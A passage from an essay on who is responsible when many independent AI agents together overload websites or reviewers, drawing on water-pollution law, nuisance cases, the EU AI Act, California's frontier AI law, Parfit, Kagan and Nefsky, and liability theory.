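ΣWLA is the sum of the shares for sources that discharge at a known point, such as factories and sewage works. ΣLA is the sum of the shares for diffuse sources, such as farmland, and for natural background pollution. MOS is a margin of safety. For example, if a river can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day, the state might allot 50 to factories and sewage works and 40 to diffuse and natural sources, and leave 10 as the margin.

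Factories and sewage works have permits, and regulators write their shares into those permits. For diffuse pollution, the Act relies largely on voluntary measures. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed state officials about 191 of these plans, all more than five years old. The officials said that 83% of plans had met their targets for factories and similar sources, but only 20% had met those for diffuse pollution. Few of the polluted waters had fully reached the standard. Runoff from thousands of fields is also harder to measure than the flow from a pipe, so the reliance on voluntary measures may explain only part of the gap.

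A website's owner can use the same method for operators it knows, giving each a share of the servers' capacity and refusing requests above it. Anonymous visitors are more like the farms, since the owner can set aside capacity for them but can't enforce a share for each one.

### Which approach suits which agents

When one operator runs all the agents, the law can add up what they do. Control is a better test than knowledge, because a knowledge test would reward an operator for keeping poor records. The control test also applies however many names the operator uses, although someone has to discover that the names belong to the same operator. Credentials that bind agents to a party could help with that.

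Many operators may instead use the same model. Their agents may act alike, but nobody controls them all, and using the same product isn't an agreement. The closest thing to a broker is the company that hosts the model. It could notice that 10,000 customers' agents were about to visit one site, and slow them down. But it may see only the text going in and out of the model, while the agents' requests to the site come from the customers' own computers. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, there may be no central host that could step in.

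A common gatekeeper can also create problems. A host that staggered its customers' visits to a website would help everyone, but if it coordinated the prices that competing shops' agents charged, it could be organising a cartel. Competition law can treat a shared intermediary as part of one.

Unrelated agents that react to the same signal have no common owner or gatekeeper. A limit on the total can still work if someone controls the resource, as an exchange does when it halts trading. Otherwise, someone first needs the authority to set that limit.

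Reid and colleagues treat the lack of such an authority as a risk in itself. Their August 2026 framework sorts systems of agents by who can govern them. One organisation may run every agent, or several may accept a common set of rules. In what they call an open environment, agents meet without shared rules, and no one has the authority to issue identities, order a shutdown across operators or set rules for all of them. Participants can adopt standards voluntarily, but these never cover every agent.

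In such an environment, many agents may respond independently to a market price or reputation score, and each response becomes part of the signal the next agent reads. A company that has tested its own agents thoroughly can still be involved in the result. It also can't tell how many of the other agents run on the same model.

The framework's advice to companies is mostly defensive. Companies can distrust unknown agents, put hard limits on their own agents' actions, and help build shared standards. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that no company or voluntary group can close, but don't recommend policies to close them. The record on diffuse water pollution is a reason not to expect too much from voluntary standards, though software is easier to change than farmland.

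Identifying the people behind the agents would only partly help. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to the framework. That is about 88 agents per person, so a limit on each person could have made a large difference. But if a thousand strangers each send one agent to a website, identifying all of them would not reveal a violation.

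Two old English cases deal with this situation. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), a dispute about a blocked right of way, one judge imagined a hundred people each leaving a wheelbarrow on the path. One wheelbarrow would be no real obstacle, but a hundred would, and the judge said no owner could defend himself by pointing out that his own did no damage. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two men ran merry-go-rounds with noisy organs near the same house. The court held that each man was answerable for the combined noise if it was unlawful and each knew what the other was doing.

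These cases show that courts can hold people responsible even if they never agreed to act together. But the cases involved only a few neighbours, and the remedy in *Lambton* was an order to stop the noise. An order against a thousand operators in 40 countries, most of whom wouldn't have known about the others, would be much harder to obtain.

### What AI laws cover

The EU's AI Act is the most obvious place to look for a rule on combined effects, because it covers "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce such risks. But the Act, unlike financial regulators, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread widely. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

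A developer in this category arguably has to consider what many copies of its model might do together, since the duty covers risks from the model's use. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act supports this reading, because it lists interactions with other AI models, including miscoordination and conflict, among the possible sources of risk. However, the code names only four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include overloaded websites or waves of identical orders.

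The Act also sets no limit on how many agents an operator may run or on the load that agents may place on others. A swarm of small models could do the same damage as a swarm of large ones without triggering the duties on systemic risk. And if agents built on five companies' models overload a server together, the Act makes no one responsible for assessing the combination.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Many small losses from separate incidents would not qualify, even if they added up to more than $1 billion.

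New EU rules on product liability will cover software, including AI, sold from December 9, 2026. Victims can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A volunteer who loses a month to reading reports can't claim under these rules, and neither can a business whose website goes down. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

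### Can an act be wrong if it makes no perceptible difference?

A sender whose agent obeyed every rule may still have acted wrongly. The natural defence is that one agent among a thousand made no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of a thousand torturers. At first each torturer has one victim and turns a dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

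Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers still act wrongly, and offered two explanations. Pain may worsen by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer harms a thousand people slightly. Or an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody alone. The second explanation applies only if the people involved know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way.

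Parfit also rejected the idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of the total. Suppose it takes four people to rescue a hundred trapped miners. Three are already going, and either you or someone else could be the fourth. If you join them, your share is 25 lives. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people alone, and the other person takes your place with the miners. Your share is smaller if you leave, but 110 people survive instead of 100.

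The view that acts can be wrong as a set doesn't seem to give an individual a reason to stop. If the other 999 torturers press their buttons anyway, the victims gain nothing noticeable when one refuses.

Shelly Kagan offered a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should expect to cause one chicken's death on average, the same as if the butcher ordered them one by one.

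Kagan argued that supposedly imperceptible harms work the same way. If you asked a torture victim after each turn of the dial how they felt, the first answer would be "fine" and the last would be "terrible". At some point the answer must change, so some turn must make a perceptible difference, and any torturer might be the one who makes it.

In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky denied that there has to be a decisive turn. "Terrible" pain may have no sharp boundary, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. The victim has to change their answer at some turn, but the pain need not have felt different there. If no single turn matters, the act can't be wrong because it had a one in a thousand chance of being the decisive one.

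Nefsky later proposed, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on it. The act can help as long as the result could still fail to happen because too few people act that way. Holding back can therefore help to prevent a harm while it is still uncertain whether enough others will hold back too, but not once the harm is certain.

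A server that fails above a fixed load fits Kagan's account well, but the chance that one more agent causes the failure can depend heavily on how correlated the agents' activity is. The website described earlier copes with 100 active agents, and 1,000 agents are each active in one minute out of twenty. If they are independent, the chance that exactly 100 are active when another one arrives is about 1 in 20 billion, so adding an agent is practically harmless. If their activity has a correlation of 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 470 under the beta-binomial distribution. The philosopher Mark Budolfson raises a related objection to Kagan's argument, that spare capacity in a supply chain can make one purchase far less likely to matter than the average suggests.

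In a queue, one act may make a large difference. When 260 people each send one report a year to the reviewer who handles ten a week, an additional report adds less than three days of waiting in total, about half of it for its own sender. When 494 people do so, an additional report adds about 40 weeks, of which its sender bears two. The rest is spread over many people, who may not notice who caused it. The sender has done the same thing in both cases and usually can't see how long the queue is.

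### The operator, the developer or the platform

Legal responsibility doesn't have to follow moral blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply. For a swarm, that might be the operators, the model's developer, or the website or marketplace where the agents act.

Operators are the natural choice because they decide how many agents to run, benefit from what the agents do, and can cap their agents' combined activity. This argument weakens as the number of operators grows. Suppose 1,000 agents together cause an outage that costs a website $10,000. If one operator ran 900 of them, its share would be $9,000, which is enough to be worth claiming. If each agent had a different operator, each share would be $10, and finding the operators would cost far more than that. Making one of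 them pay for the whole outage would also be harsh, since it could not see or stop the others.

A developer can change how every copy of its model behaves. It could, for example, train its agents to wait a random time before they react to news, or to stop retrying when a site is slow. One such change might cost less than thousands of separate precautions by operators. There is also a precedent for dividing the cost of harm among companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken to sue several manufacturers, although she couldn't show whose pills had caused the harm. Each could be ordered to pay damages in proportion to its market share.

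But in that case the drug itself was harmful, whereas a model that sends one sensible request may have no defect. The developer doesn't choose how many agents its customers run or what they use them for. If it were liable for the total harm, it would have a strong reason to watch everything those customers did, which a developer that releases its model for download couldn't do. Liability for careless defaults, such as agents that retry without pause, would be easier to justify than liability for every overload.

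The platform is often the only party that sees the total, and it can refuse requests before they do damage. A marketplace that earns money from agents' trades can reasonably bear the cost of controlling them, as brokers do. But holding curl's maintainers responsible for the number of reports they receive would make little sense, because they are the ones who suffer from it. A platform that had to pay for every overload might also shut out all agents, including useful ones.

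The case for responsibility is therefore strongest against an operator with a large fleet, a developer whose defaults make overloads worse, and a commercial platform that ignores a total it can see. A thousand strangers who each kept to a website's posted limit have the weakest case against them, because they could fairly assume the limit was safe and most had no idea the others were coming. After the first crash, the website's owner can lower the limit and publish the reason. Anyone who still sends 60 requests a minute is then breaking a rule, and knows that the combined traffic can crash the site.
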